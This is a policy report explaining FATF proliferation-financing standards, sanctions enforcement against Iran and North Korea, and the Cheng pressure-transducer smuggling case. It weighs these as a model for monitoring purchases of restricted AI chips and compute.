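# FATF proliferation-financing standards as a model for monitoring purchases of restricted AI chips and compute

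## What is proliferation financing, and why are banks asked to watch for it?

Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for the missiles that deliver them, or for the materials and equipment that go into them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that governments use to make banks guard against it. The FATF began with rules against money laundering, and most banks treat the weapons rules as an addition to those. This is an awkward fit because weapons programmes buy much of what they need from respectable manufacturers, through firms that look like ordinary customers, and the payments look like ordinary trade.

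### One purchase, and who saw what

A pressure transducer converts gas pressure into an electrical signal. It has many commercial uses but also helps regulate the gas in centrifuges that enrich uranium, so it is a dual-use good, meaning one with both civilian and weapons uses. Fewer than ten firms in the world make the type that enrichment needs, according to The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016). Specialists call it a chokepoint technology because good control over sales by those few firms could stop a secret enrichment plant.

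In 2009 a customer in Iran turned to a Chinese trader named Sihai Cheng to get pressure transducers from MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company. US export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send some goods to certain places or users, barred any shipment to Iran but allowed licensed shipments to China, so the buyers had to appear Chinese. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*, a case history by a nonproliferation research group, an employee at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary set up two shell companies to pose as the users of the parts, and colleagues put the names of real Chinese firms on other orders. Cheng dealt with them as the representative of a Hong Kong trading firm that served as a front company, a seemingly ordinary business that hides the real buyer. Between April 2009 and January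 2011 he ordered more than 1,000 transducers for over $1.8 million, or very roughly $1,500 apiece.

The manufacturer's head office knew what the part was and what it could do, but it had a false name for the user. It applied for the export licences in good faith, and the Department of Commerce granted them on the same false names. A customs officer checking the shipment would have seen an American parent company sending licensed goods to its own subsidiary. Cheng then inspected the parts in the Shanghai Free Trade Zone and removed their serial numbers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The parts went on to Tehran in small batches. A carrier on that leg knew the destination but had little evidence that the parts were American or licensed only for China.

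Neither the Wisconsin Project nor the Justice Department describes the payments, so we can only infer what the banks saw. The trading firm's own bank would probably have seen a Hong Kong company paying a supplier of industrial instruments in Shanghai, which is an ordinary payment. A correspondent bank, which carries payments for other banks and usually doesn't know their customers, would have seen only two names, an amount and perhaps a few words of description. The description can be useless. Kassenova (2020), in *The Exploitation of the Global Financial System for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, cited a purchase of American chemical equipment that ended up in Syria. The wire transfer described the equipment as "laboratory spare parts." In open-account trade, where the buyer pays the seller directly and no bank examines the shipping documents,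 a bank may have no other information.

Sellers can sometimes spot a suspicious order much more easily than banks can. Kassenova describes a 2006 case in which an Iranian company ordered sensitive biological research equipment from Norway, supposedly for a civilian laboratory. The supplier noticed that the equipment was better than such a laboratory would need and did not fit the room, which a bank clerk could not have worked out from a payment message.

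Cheng was eventually caught. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods* reports that 1,185 transducers reached Iran through him. Their end user was Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for Iran's centrifuge programme.

### Raising money and spending it

Proliferation financing has no universally accepted definition. The FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) uses a working definition that covers raising, moving or making available funds or other assets for weapons of mass destruction, their means of delivery and related materials, including dual-use goods when the buyer has no legitimate use for them. The FATF wants an official definition in its glossary within five years, because differences between countries' definitions hinder cross-border cooperation. When it asks countries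 to assess their "proliferation financing risk", it uses the term much more narrowly, to mean only the risk that somebody will breach, evade or fail to apply certain UN asset freezes.

The broad definition covers two activities that look quite different to a bank. One is raising money for a weapons programme, and North Korea is the leading case. It stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency company ByBit in February 2025. It also sells wigs and false eyelashes, which made up nearly 60 percent of its exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024. UN sanctions do not forbid buying the wigs, though the FATF notes that the trading companies behind them are subordinate to entities on the UN list.

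The other activity is paying for goods, as Cheng did. Brewer (2018), in *The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation*, adds a stage between the two, in which the state moves its funds into the international financial system and disguises them. This is a routine transfer for a country under no sanctions, but a major challenge for one whose banks have lost most of their foreign connections. Brewer, a former financial expert on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on Iran, also points out that a young programme has to buy abroad, while a mature one spends mostly at home, on salaries and infrastructure.

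Banks have a role because proliferation involves buying goods abroad. Procurement networks (the buyers, front companies, brokers and shippers who obtain restricted goods for a hidden end user) want high-quality parts, and the reputable manufacturers who make them expect payment through reputable banks. Smugglers can relabel a crate or remove a serial number, but someone still has to pay the invoice. A bank may also hold years of records on the same customer, and the hope is that an investigator could use them to reconstruct a whole network. Brewer concedes that proliferation payments are almost certainly few among the millions of trade payments banks process each day, and that most governments prefer to stop goods, partly because seized shipments are easier to count as successes.

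### Clean money, forbidden purpose

Brewer describes proliferation financing as linear, because money goes in at one end and goods come out at the other. The money may have come from an ordinary state budget, but the law forbids what it buys. Brewer contrasts this with money laundering, which starts with a crime and is circular. A drug dealer, for example, disguises the source of cash by passing it through accounts and companies until it returns to the dealer looking legitimate.

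Proliferation financing is harder to detect than money laundering because a procurement payment makes commercial sense, while laundering tends to leave transactions that make little. Real goods change hands, often at a plausible price. The sums are usually unremarkable too, as Kassenova observes, which makes proliferation financing more like terrorist financing than laundering. But terrorist financing does not normally look like a company buying industrial equipment, and detecting it does not require judging whether a valve or a vacuum pump is sensitive, which banks lack the expertise to do.

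Even a bank with that expertise would often find nothing wrong. Data from the UN's Iran panel, which Brewer cites, suggest that perhaps 10 percent of shipments to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes contained goods on the international control lists. The rest were largely standard industrial items. Buyers also order equipment just below the technical threshold that would require a licence. Many export control systems have a "catch-all" rule that requires exporters to apply for a licence even for unlisted items, but it relies on the exporter knowing or suspecting that the item is for weapons use.

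Proliferation financing and money laundering sometimes overlap. North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency is criminal money from the start, and Karl Lee, a Chinese middleman who supplied Iran with missile parts, laundered his profits. Banks have sometimes uncovered proliferation financing because they spotted signs of laundering. Anti-laundering controls therefore catch some weapons buyers, mainly those who handle money the way other criminals do. They are much less likely to catch a careful buyer with a real trading company and a legitimate source of funds.

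### The FATF

The leaders of the G7 countries created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, describes the concern at the time about drug money and cites a UN estimate that drug trafficking worldwide brought in $300 billion in 1987. The FATF began with 16 members. Within a year it had agreed on 40 standards, called Recommendations, and in 1991 it began checking whether members were following them. It took on terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

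The FATF took up the financing of weapons proliferation later, in two steps. Its revised mandate of 2008 already envisaged work on the subject, according to the *Declaration of the Ministers and Representatives of the Financial Action Task Force* from April 2012. The FATF added a standard on proliferation financing to its Recommendations in February 2012, and its anniversary history dates the change to that year.

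The FATF's standards do not rest on a treaty, and the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) disclaims any intention to create legal rights or obligations. Members make a political commitment to carry out the Recommendations and to undergo mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries review both their laws and how well those laws work. The FATF has about 40 members, which make decisions by consensus. Nine regional bodies extend the system to most of the world, and by the FATF's count more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the Recommendations. The FATF has no investigators, cannot seize funds, and does not punish banks directly. Governments turn the Recommendations into national law and enforce that law against their own banks.

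UN Security Council resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, including those that impose sanctions, bind every member state. The FATF's proliferation-financing standards are largely based on these resolutions.

### What banks have to work with

Banks start with customer due diligence, also called "know your customer" checks. They establish who the customer is, what business it does, and who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner). Software then compares customers and payments with lists of sanctioned people and firms, a step called name screening. Kassenova (2018), in *Challenges With Implementing Proliferation Financing Controls*, reports that a false-alarm rate of 95 percent is not unusual, often because innocent people have names similar to those on the lists. Staff must write up each false alarm, she reports.

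In transaction monitoring, software and staff search for payments that do not fit what the bank knows about the customer, rather than checking names. They use red flags, which are published signs that something deserves a closer look. Chambers, summarising 2021 FATF guidance, lists several, including a customer who deals in complex equipment without the technical background for it and an account that lies dormant for a long time and then becomes very busy. A bank that suspects a transaction files a confidential suspicious activity report with its country's financial intelligence unit. The unit, which is normally not a police force, analyses reports from many institutions and passes on what looks like evidence of a crime.

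Banks pass information to the authorities but get little back. Kassenova writes that they rarely learn whether a report was useful, and that confidentiality rules make it hard for them to share suspicions even with their own foreign branches. They also don't usually deal with export licensing offices or customs, which have the technical specialists and records of refused licences that banks lack. Customs can also inspect shipments. Kassenova advises banks to concentrate on customers and payment patterns and not to try to judge the goods. That seems right, though it leaves banks dependent on someone else to tell them which customers matter.

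### Names and purposes

A list-based control applies to a party because of who it is. North Korea's Tanchon Commercial Bank is on the UN sanctions list, so every country must freeze any funds Tanchon holds and make sure nobody provides it with more. Lawyers call this duty targeted financial sanctions, and banks can automate much of it.

An activity-based prohibition covers payments for a particular purpose, whoever makes them. Security Council Resolution 1874 of 2009, for example, requires countries to prevent financial services that could contribute to North Korea's weapons or missile programmes. Software cannot match a payment against this kind of requirement. The UK government's *National risk assessment of proliferation financing* explains that, in practice, the duty means identifying high-risk customers and transactions and examining them more closely.

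The two overlap because the freeze also covers people who act on behalf of a listed party, as the FATF's *Guidance on Counter Proliferation Financing* (2018) makes clear, and these people may not be on any list themselves. In the transducer case, the final recipient, Kalaye Electric, was a US-designated proliferator, but several sales separated it from the order that MKS received. Screening a payment from a Hong Kong trading company to Shanghai for the name "Kalaye" would have found nothing.

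The FATF accepts in the same guidance that lists alone cannot deal with illicit procurement, which is why the Security Council added prohibitions on activities. But the FATF's mutual evaluations test the asset freezes, not these prohibitions. Governments have therefore most closely measured the part of the regime that a well-made front company can most easily avoid.

### AI chips as dual-use goods

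AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run AI models, are also dual-use goods. So, in effect, is compute, the capacity of those chips, whether owned or rented remotely from a data centre. The United States already restricts exports of some AI chips. Any ban on acquiring them, under US law or a future international agreement, would have to deal with buyers who, like Cheng, put a plausible company between themselves and the seller. Rented compute may be even harder to police, because there is no delivery for customs to inspect and the payment is one of the few traces left. A bank may not be able to recognise that trace, since it knows so little about what its customers are buying.

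## What do the FATF standards require of countries and banks?

Four of the FATF's forty Recommendations deal with proliferation financing. Recommendation 7 requires an asset freeze, Recommendation 1 requires countries and firms to assess their risk, Recommendation 2 requires government agencies to work together, and Recommendation 15 extends the rules to cryptocurrency businesses. This section covers Recommendation 7 first because the "risk" in Recommendation 1 is the risk that this freeze will fail.

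### From a UN listing to a frozen account

The UN Security Council can name a person or organisation in the annex to a resolution, or leave the decision to a sanctions committee made up of all fifteen Council members. The North Korea committee works by consensus, so any member can keep a name off the list. In April 2009 it listed Tanchon Commercial Bank, which handled money for North Korea's main arms dealer. The list has stayed short, with 80 people and 75 organisations in 2024. Registering a new front company takes days, but the fifteen governments can take years to agree to list it, and may never agree.

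Each country then has to give the listing legal force. In some countries a UN listing binds everyone automatically, while in others a ministry first has to publish an order. The FATF wants this to happen "without delay", which its glossary defines as ideally within a matter of hours of the UN decision. The glossary doesn't set an exact limit, but evaluators have tended to accept about 24 hours. Speed matters because the owner of an account can empty it in minutes, which is also why nobody may warn the owner beforehand.

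The duty to freeze applies to everyone in the country, including landlords and machine-tool makers, though banks hold more of the assets. A bank loads the new entry into its screening software, along with any aliases, birth dates and passport numbers that the UN supplies, and checks it against existing customers and incoming payments. If the bank finds an account, it must block everything the listed party owns or controls, even if the money has nothing to do with weapons. This includes a missile official's personal savings and any account the official shares with a spouse.

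The bank must also make sure that no funds or other assets reach the listed party "directly or indirectly". The FATF's *Guidance on Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment and Mitigation* (2021) says this duty extends to people acting for a listed party and to entities the party owns or controls. Paying a listed company's electricity bill would benefit the company indirectly, even though the money goes to the power supplier. The duty also covers sending the company a vacuum pump, because the FATF counts goods and other economic resources as assets.

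The FATF does not say how large a stake amounts to ownership, and countries have set slightly different thresholds. US rules freeze a company's assets if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it. UK rules do so if a listed person owns more than 50 percent or controls the company in some other way. If a listed person owns exactly half of a company, the US rule applies, but the UK rule applies only if that person also controls it.

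OFSI's *What are UK financial sanctions?*, a checklist from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, tells firms to screen beneficial owners as well as customers. It also tells them to understand what the funds are for and where they are going, which goes beyond matching names. A criminal breach can lead to up to seven years in prison. OFSI can also impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, so a firm can be penalised even if it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

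A bank must report to the authorities any account it freezes and any attempted transaction it stops. Unlike a suspicious activity report, this kind of report records an action the law required, and the bank doesn't need to explain what it thinks the customer was doing.

The frozen money still belongs to the listed party. UN resolutions let governments release some of it for basic expenses such as food, rent, medicine and legal fees. The government notifies the sanctions committee and can go ahead if the committee doesn't object within five working days. "Extraordinary" expenses need the committee's approval. A listed person can petition for removal from the list through a UN office called the Focal Point, but the committee decides. Countries must also have a way to release the funds of people who only share a name with somebody on the list.

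### Two weapons programmes

Recommendation 7 covers freezes that the Security Council has ordered against North Korea's and Iran's programmes. The Council has not ordered this kind of freeze against other countries that have had chemical or nuclear programmes.

The North Korean sanctions began with Resolution 1718, which the Council adopted in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Later resolutions, most of them responses to further nuclear or missile tests, have only expanded this part of Recommendation 7, adding names and many trade and banking restrictions.

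The sanctions on Iran covered by Recommendation 7 have changed over time. Resolution 1737 of December 2006 ordered the first freeze, and its annex named Kalaye Electric, the company that later received Sihai Cheng's pressure transducers. Three more resolutions added names between 2007 and 2010. In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and terminated the earlier resolutions, but kept a freeze on a shorter list of names until October 2023. For almost two years after that, Recommendation 7 applied in practice only to North Korea.

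Resolution 2231 also included a mechanism, known as snapback, for restoring the old sanctions. According to the law firm HFW, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was failing significantly to perform its side. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief, or the old sanctions would return automatically. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here they could veto only the continued relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no. Participants had until 18 October 2025 to use the mechanism.

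France, Germany and the UK triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran at the end of August 2025. According to the FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, six earlier resolutions came back into force at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September. Two of them, 1696 and 1835, contain no asset freeze, so only the other four matter for a bank's screening software.

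Recommendation 7 applies to whatever proliferation-related asset freezes the Security Council currently has in force, so it widened as soon as the Iranian freezes returned, and the FATF made only "minor reference updates" to its texts. The FATF's binding list therefore grows and shrinks with the Council's decisions, some of which have more to do with diplomacy than with whether a company still buys centrifuge parts.

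The EU's response to the snapback shows roughly how quickly a listing reaches governments and firms. The snapback took effect late on a Saturday. On the Monday, the Council of the European Union decided to reimpose its own suspended sanctions, according to FIN-FSA's *Sanctions against Iran reimposed* (2025). FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, published that notice on 16 October, urging the firms it supervises to take account of the prohibitions and freezes. The EU measures did not depend on this reminder, but a small firm that relied on its supervisor for news would have learned of them almost three weeks late.

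Even the Monday decision took longer than "a matter of hours", despite the 30 days' notice that snapback gave. Iranian companies had the same notice, although a freeze is supposed to surprise the owner of the money. The damage in Europe was probably small, because the EU had kept its own freezes on many of the same names when the UN ones expired in 2023. A country that relied on the UN list alone would not have had that protection.

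China and Russia reject the snapback as legally invalid and say that the old resolutions remain terminated. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but China is a full member, and Cheng's network ran through Shanghai and Hong Kong. The G7's statement on the snapback urges all UN members to apply the returning sanctions in full. The countries through which Iranian buyers work are much less certain to do so than the wording of Recommendation 7 suggests.

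### What Recommendation 7 leaves out

FATF Recommendation 7 incorporates only the asset freeze from Resolution 1737, whose paragraph 12 orders countries to freeze the assets of named parties. It omits paragraph 6, which orders countries to prevent financial assistance, investment, brokering and other services connected with the supply of prohibited nuclear and missile goods to Iran, whoever provides or receives the money. Both paragraphs bind every UN member.

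The North Korean resolutions also prohibit certain activities, and some of these prohibitions are easy to apply. Resolution 2270 of 2016 bans North Korean banks from opening branches abroad and requires banks elsewhere to end their correspondent relationships with them. Resolution 2321, later the same year, limits each North Korean embassy to one bank account. A bank can check both without judging what a product such as a vacuum pump will be used for. The rules covering any financial service that could contribute to the weapons programmes are harder to apply, and Resolution 2094 of 2013 clarifies that they include cash carried by couriers.

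Countries and banks also have duties of vigilance, under which they watch certain dealings closely but decide for themselves how to respond. Resolution 1803 of 2008, for example, called on states to watch their banks' dealings with all banks based in Iran, particularly Bank Melli and Bank Saderat, but did not order anyone to freeze those two banks' funds.

Resolution 1540 is broader than any of these. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to several countries. The resolution has no list of names and singles out no country. It requires every state to prohibit non-state actors, meaning people and organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw financing such acquisitions. It also requires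 export controls, including controls on funds and services for exports that would contribute to proliferation.

On paper, Resolution 1540 addresses what procurement networks do much more directly than Recommendation 7. But it leaves each state to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and banks cannot screen transactions against it automatically. The FATF places it outside Recommendation 7, along with the activity-based prohibitions on North Korea and Iran. Governments must still meet all of these obligations as UN members, although FATF evaluations do not assess whether they do.

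The FATF has addressed the wider duties in guidance. In October 2007 it issued a paper on the activity-based prohibitions of Resolution 1737, which it later merged with two others. The merged guidance, *The Implementation of Financial Provisions of United Nations Security Council Resolutions*, covers asset freezes, activity-based prohibitions and vigilance measures. Countries are not required to follow it.

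The FATF probably limited its requirement to asset freezes because compliance with a freeze can be tested, though this left out much of what the Security Council had ordered. An evaluator can find out when a name went on the UN list, when the listing became binding in national law and how many banks added the name to their screening systems that day. It is much harder to establish that a country's banks "prevented" financial services that could have contributed to a missile, since nobody knows how many such services there were.

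### The 2020 revision

FATF Recommendation 1 already required countries and firms to assess their exposure to money laundering and terrorist financing. In October 2020 the FATF revised it to require them also to identify, assess, understand and mitigate their proliferation-financing risk. The duty applies to banks and other financial institutions, cryptocurrency businesses, and certain professions such as lawyers, accountants and company-formation agents.

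The FATF says that proliferation financing risk "refers strictly and only" to the possible breach, non-implementation or evasion of the freezes in Recommendation 7. This narrow definition rules out looking at purchases and their purposes.

The guidance traces the risk to two sources, which are breach or non-implementation, and evasion. In the first, a listed party gets money because someone failed at a routine task. For example, the government may have published the name late, or the bank may have had a poor screening system or untrained staff. In evasion, the listed party deliberately gets around the sanctions, perhaps through front companies, joint ventures, dummy accounts or middlemen. The two problems need largely different remedies, since a bank can prevent many breaches by updating its screening software every morning, but that does little against a front company.

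The guidance treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, a scheme banks already know from assessing money-laundering risk. For an insurer that covers cargo ships, the threat might be a listed North Korean shipping company, the vulnerability might be that the insurer never asks who owns the company registered as a vessel's owner, and the consequence would be a listed company sailing with valid insurance. The insurer also separates inherent risk, which exists before it runs any checks, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. The FATF's example of residual risk is a firm that still cannot identify sanctioned parties after improving its screening.

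To avoid creating a second bureaucracy, the FATF lets firms assess proliferation-financing risk within their existing sanctions programmes, and countries can include their own assessment in a wider national risk assessment. A country may exempt a type of firm from the assessment if it can show that the risk is low, but it may not exempt anyone from the duty to freeze the assets of listed persons. For example, a village savings cooperative might never have to write a proliferation-financing assessment, but it would still have to block an account held by a listed person.

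Even under the narrow definition, judging whether listed parties are evading the freeze means looking at the kinds of business they might use to do so. The FATF therefore suggests that a country consider how many dual-use or export-controlled goods it produces and how these goods are traded. It adds that understanding the wider risk of proliferation, though not required, may help in understanding the narrow one. So a bank may well have a reason under Recommendation 1 to examine a payment for controlled goods, because a listed party might be behind it. Once the bank has satisfied itself that none is, the FATF standard requires nothing further.

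### Where the binding standard stops

Four purchases or payments show where this leaves a bank. The third recalls the American chemical equipment that ended up in Syria.

| Payment | Does Recommendation 7 cover it? | Other rules that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| A customer wires money to Tanchon Commercial Bank | Yes, and screening should catch it | UN restrictions on North Korean banks |
| A Hong Kong trader buys pressure transducers on behalf of Kalaye Electric | Yes, although no listed name appears | UN ban on financing prohibited nuclear goods for Iran; export controls |
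| A trader buys chemical equipment for a Syrian weapons programme, with no listed party involved | No | Export controls; Resolution 1540, if the parties are non-state actors |
| A trader buys a controlled machine tool for an unlisted company with no link to a listed one | No | Export controls |

The second and fourth payments may look identical to the bank, because both go from an ordinary trading company to an ordinary supplier. In the second, the trader is acting for a listed party, so the trader's own funds are subject to the freeze. In the fourth, there is no listed party, so Recommendation 7 does not apply, even though the buyer has lied on an export licence and the tool is going to a secret weapons workshop. The fourth payment may be illegal under national law, but it falls outside the FATF's binding standard on proliferation financing.

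Better detection would help with the second payment but not the fourth. If banks could identify who was behind every front company, they would find many more breaches of Recommendation 7, along with illegal purchases that it does not cover. A purchase of export-controlled AI chips would usually fall outside Recommendation 7, like the machine tool, because the Security Council keeps no list of forbidden AI developers.

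There is a case for limiting the standard to the two programmes that the Security Council judged dangerous enough to sanction. Banks already struggle to find the listed parties, and might achieve little by chasing every misused machine tool. But the limit makes sense only if the lists keep up with the networks, and a committee in which any member can block a name is poorly suited to keeping them current.

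### Cooperation between agencies

Recommendation 2 addresses the gap between the agencies that understand the goods and those that track payments. It requires countries to have national policies on money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, and to put an authority or other mechanism in charge of them. Policymakers, the financial intelligence unit, police, supervisors and other agencies must be able to cooperate and exchange information on both policy and individual cases. The FATF's interpretive note includes customs, intelligence agencies and export-control authorities among those that should take part.

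Recommendation 2 requires channels for sharing information between agencies, which could in principle make up for some of what a bank cannot see. For example, an export licensing office that has refused a licence to a suspicious buyer could tell the financial intelligence unit, which could search its reports for the buyer's name and ask banks about related accounts. Banks would then have a reason to look at a customer who is on no sanctions list. However, Recommendation 2 does not require the licensing office to hand over every refusal, and it gives banks no right to see them. A country might satisfy it with an active joint unit or, less usefully, with a committee that meets a few times a year.

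### A risk assessment in practice

The UK has written the 2020 revision into law in some detail. Its main anti-money-laundering regulations, *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* (2017), now require the Treasury to assess proliferation-financing risk and, where appropriate, identify the sectors at greater and lower risk. The Treasury must use the results to consider where to put resources, and must also consider whether anyone is abusing the exclusions that keep some businesses outside the regulations. It lays a report before Parliament and sends it to the supervisors of banks and other regulated firms.

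The UK government produced its first assessment in September 2021. The Treasury published the second on 23 November 2026, and Business Quarter's *Treasury identifies proliferation risks across UK finance* (2026) describes its findings. The main state threats are networks linked to North Korea and Iran, the two countries that Recommendation 7 covers. According to the assessment, both countries have grown closer to Russia. The most exposed businesses include banks, payment firms, trade finance providers, insurers, cryptocurrency companies, and lawyers and other professional advisers.

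Its main conclusion is that the UK's exposure is mostly indirect and inadvertent. British firms are more likely to insure a cargo, set up a company or process a payment in the middle of a supply chain, unable to see who is at the end of it, than to knowingly pay for missiles. This is consistent with known procurement cases and with London's role as a seller of financial and legal services to the rest of the world.

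The assessment emphasizes remote technology workers from North Korea. Such a worker gets a job or contract under a false identity, does the work, and passes the pay to a sanctioned network without the employer's knowledge. Business Quarter mentions some signs that a firm could notice, such as inconsistent identity documents or odd payment arrangements. Many businesses already know how to look for these signs of a false identity, and checking them requires no knowledge of weapons.

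Since September 2022, firms covered by the regulations have had to assess their own proliferation-financing risk and maintain suitable controls. They must take account of the national assessment and their supervisor's guidance. A bank would therefore compare the Treasury's findings with its own customers, products and the countries where it does business, then decide where to check ownership or transactions more closely. The new report gives banks more recent information for this comparison but doesn't add a new duty.

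UK regulations define proliferation financing as providing funds or financial services for almost any activity connected with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only if the act contravenes a financial sanctions obligation. This is somewhat wider than the FATF's definition of the risk, because UK sanctions go further than the UN's asset freezes. It still excludes a payment that breaches an export control but no financial sanction.

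It is hard to know how much weight to put on the finding about indirect exposure, because some of the evidence came from the firms themselves. ICAEW's *Respond to HM Treasury’s survey on proliferation financing*, an appeal from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains that the Treasury wanted case studies and data on how firms apply sanctions updates, including their rates of false alarms. The Treasury was collecting the answers for the UK's forthcoming FATF evaluation as well as for the risk assessment, and ICAEW encouraged its members to help demonstrate the strength of the UK's system. Firms that answer with that aim will probably describe the cases they caught. They have less reason to discuss their failures, and they cannot report payments they never noticed.

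## How does the FATF press countries to comply, and how many do?

The FATF puts pressure on governments mainly through mutual evaluations, like the one the UK is preparing for. It grades each government in public and, if the grades are bad enough, can put the country on a list that makes foreign banks wary of it. It cannot fine a government or shut out its banks.

### From questionnaire to published grades

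An evaluation begins with a self-assessment, in which the country's officials cite the law or regulation that meets each of the forty Recommendations and gather statistics and cases to show that the system produces results. A team of assessors, mostly officials from other governments who specialise in law, bank supervision or policing, studies this material and then visits the country, as the FATF (2026) did with the United States in March 2026. The assessors question ministries, police and supervisors, as well as banks and other firms, whose answers help them check the official account. But they have no power to search a bank's records, and most of their evidence comes from the government they are grading.

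The team drafts a report, and the government can dispute the grades before the FATF's plenary, the regular meeting of all its members, discusses and adopts it. The report is then reviewed again for quality and consistency. The plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and the FATF (2026) planned to publish them in September and October, after that review. Members have a reason to go easy on each other, since every assessor's own country will also be assessed, but the adopted reports still contain many bad grades.

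Assessors give each country two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they assess whether the country has the laws, powers and procedures that each Recommendation requires, and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they assess how far the country achieves eleven results, called Immediate Outcomes, and rate each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A moderate rating means that the country needs major improvements.

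Two of the grades deal specifically with proliferation. The grade for Recommendation 7 covers the country's law on freezing the assets of parties on the UN's lists, and the one for Immediate Outcome 11 covers how well the country applies those sanctions in practice.

### Good laws, poor results

A country can do well on Recommendation 7 and badly on Outcome 11. *Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing* (Dall and Keatinge, 2021), a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, explains what assessors look for in each. For Recommendation 7, they want a law that freezes assets without delay and a procedure for telling the private sector about newly sanctioned names. For Outcome 11, they ask whether banks know about the duty to freeze assets, whether supervisors check on them, and whether the authorities have enough staff and money.

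Assessors could give a country a good grade for its law and a low one for its results. In a hypothetical country, every UN listing becomes law as soon as the Security Council adopts it. The foreign ministry forwards each new name to the central bank, which emails it to the large commercial banks. But nobody emails the money-transfer shops, and no inspector has ever asked them whether they screen their customers. A listed company also keeps making payments through a firm that its lawyer set up, because the company registry records the lawyer's name instead of the owner's.

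A country can pass a law with one ministry and a parliamentary majority, but to satisfy Outcome 11 it needs a record of several years' work by many agencies. Dall and Keatinge point out that these include trade ministries, customs and the bodies that oversee nuclear and dual-use goods, some of which have never dealt with the FATF.

The same gap exists for money laundering and terrorist financing. In a FATF stocktaking reported by CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, 76 percent of countries were technically compliant but only 21 percent were effective.

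### Follow-up and the two lists

After an evaluation, countries report back to the FATF on what they have fixed, and those with more serious problems do so under a stricter regime called enhanced follow-up. In the current round of evaluations, each country also gets a roadmap of the most important actions to take, with a deadline.

Until now, the FATF has mostly used follow-up to regrade countries' laws. According to its seventh follow-up report on the US, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), the country was by then compliant or largely compliant with 32 of the 40 Recommendations, but its effectiveness grades still dated from 2016. A finance minister who wants to show progress before the next election therefore has much more reason to change a statute than to train bank inspectors, whose work the FATF may not grade for years.

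The countries with the worst results go through a separate review and may end up on one of two public lists. The grey list, officially "Jurisdictions Under Increased Monitoring", names countries that have agreed a plan with the FATF to fix their weaknesses. In February 2026 the FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Monaco had been on the list since June 2024 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo since October 2022.

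The black list, or "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks other countries to apply only enhanced due diligence to Myanmar, meaning closer checks on customers and transactions. For Iran and North Korea, it asks for countermeasures, which can include barring their banks from opening branches abroad and ending correspondent relationships with them. In October 2026 it kept all three countries on the list and repeated its call for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, including four specific measures against Iran.

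The FATF put these two countries on the list for weak controls in general, but it now also cites their weapons programmes. In the October 2025 list, *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025), the FATF gave "heightened proliferation financing risks" as its reason for repeating the call, and it used the same words in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). In June it also noted that Iran had reported to it five times since the start of 2024, without any material change in the status of Iran's action plan.

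The black list hasn't brought the two governments whose programmes Recommendation 7 covers into compliance. They were already under heavy sanctions and had little access to foreign banks left to lose. Listing is more of a threat to the countries where their buyers set up front companies, because those countries usually depend on trade and foreign banks.

### What a listing costs

The FATF imposes no penalty on grey-listed countries and does not ask banks to apply enhanced due diligence to them as a group. The consequences come from how governments and banks use the list. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, notifies American financial institutions of each change and tells them to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) reports the October changes and gives instructions on customers in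 high-risk countries.

A bank in New York or London typically gives every country a risk score, and a grey-listing raises it. Staff then ask customers from that country for more documents, and a payment that used to go through in a day may be delayed while they check an invoice. A small bank in the listed country that relies on a New York bank for dollar payments has to answer more questions about its own customers. If the New York bank earns only a few thousand dollars a year from the relationship, it may end it. Bankers use the term de-risking when a bank drops a whole group of customers or countries to avoid the compliance risk. Importers in the listed country then pay more to send money abroad and complain to their government, which puts pressure on it to meet a standard that has no legal force.

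There is reasonable evidence that FATF listing leads to new laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing made countries substantially more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing, and attributes this to international banks moving money away from listed countries. However, the result concerns only statutes, the part of the system that a government can change fastest.

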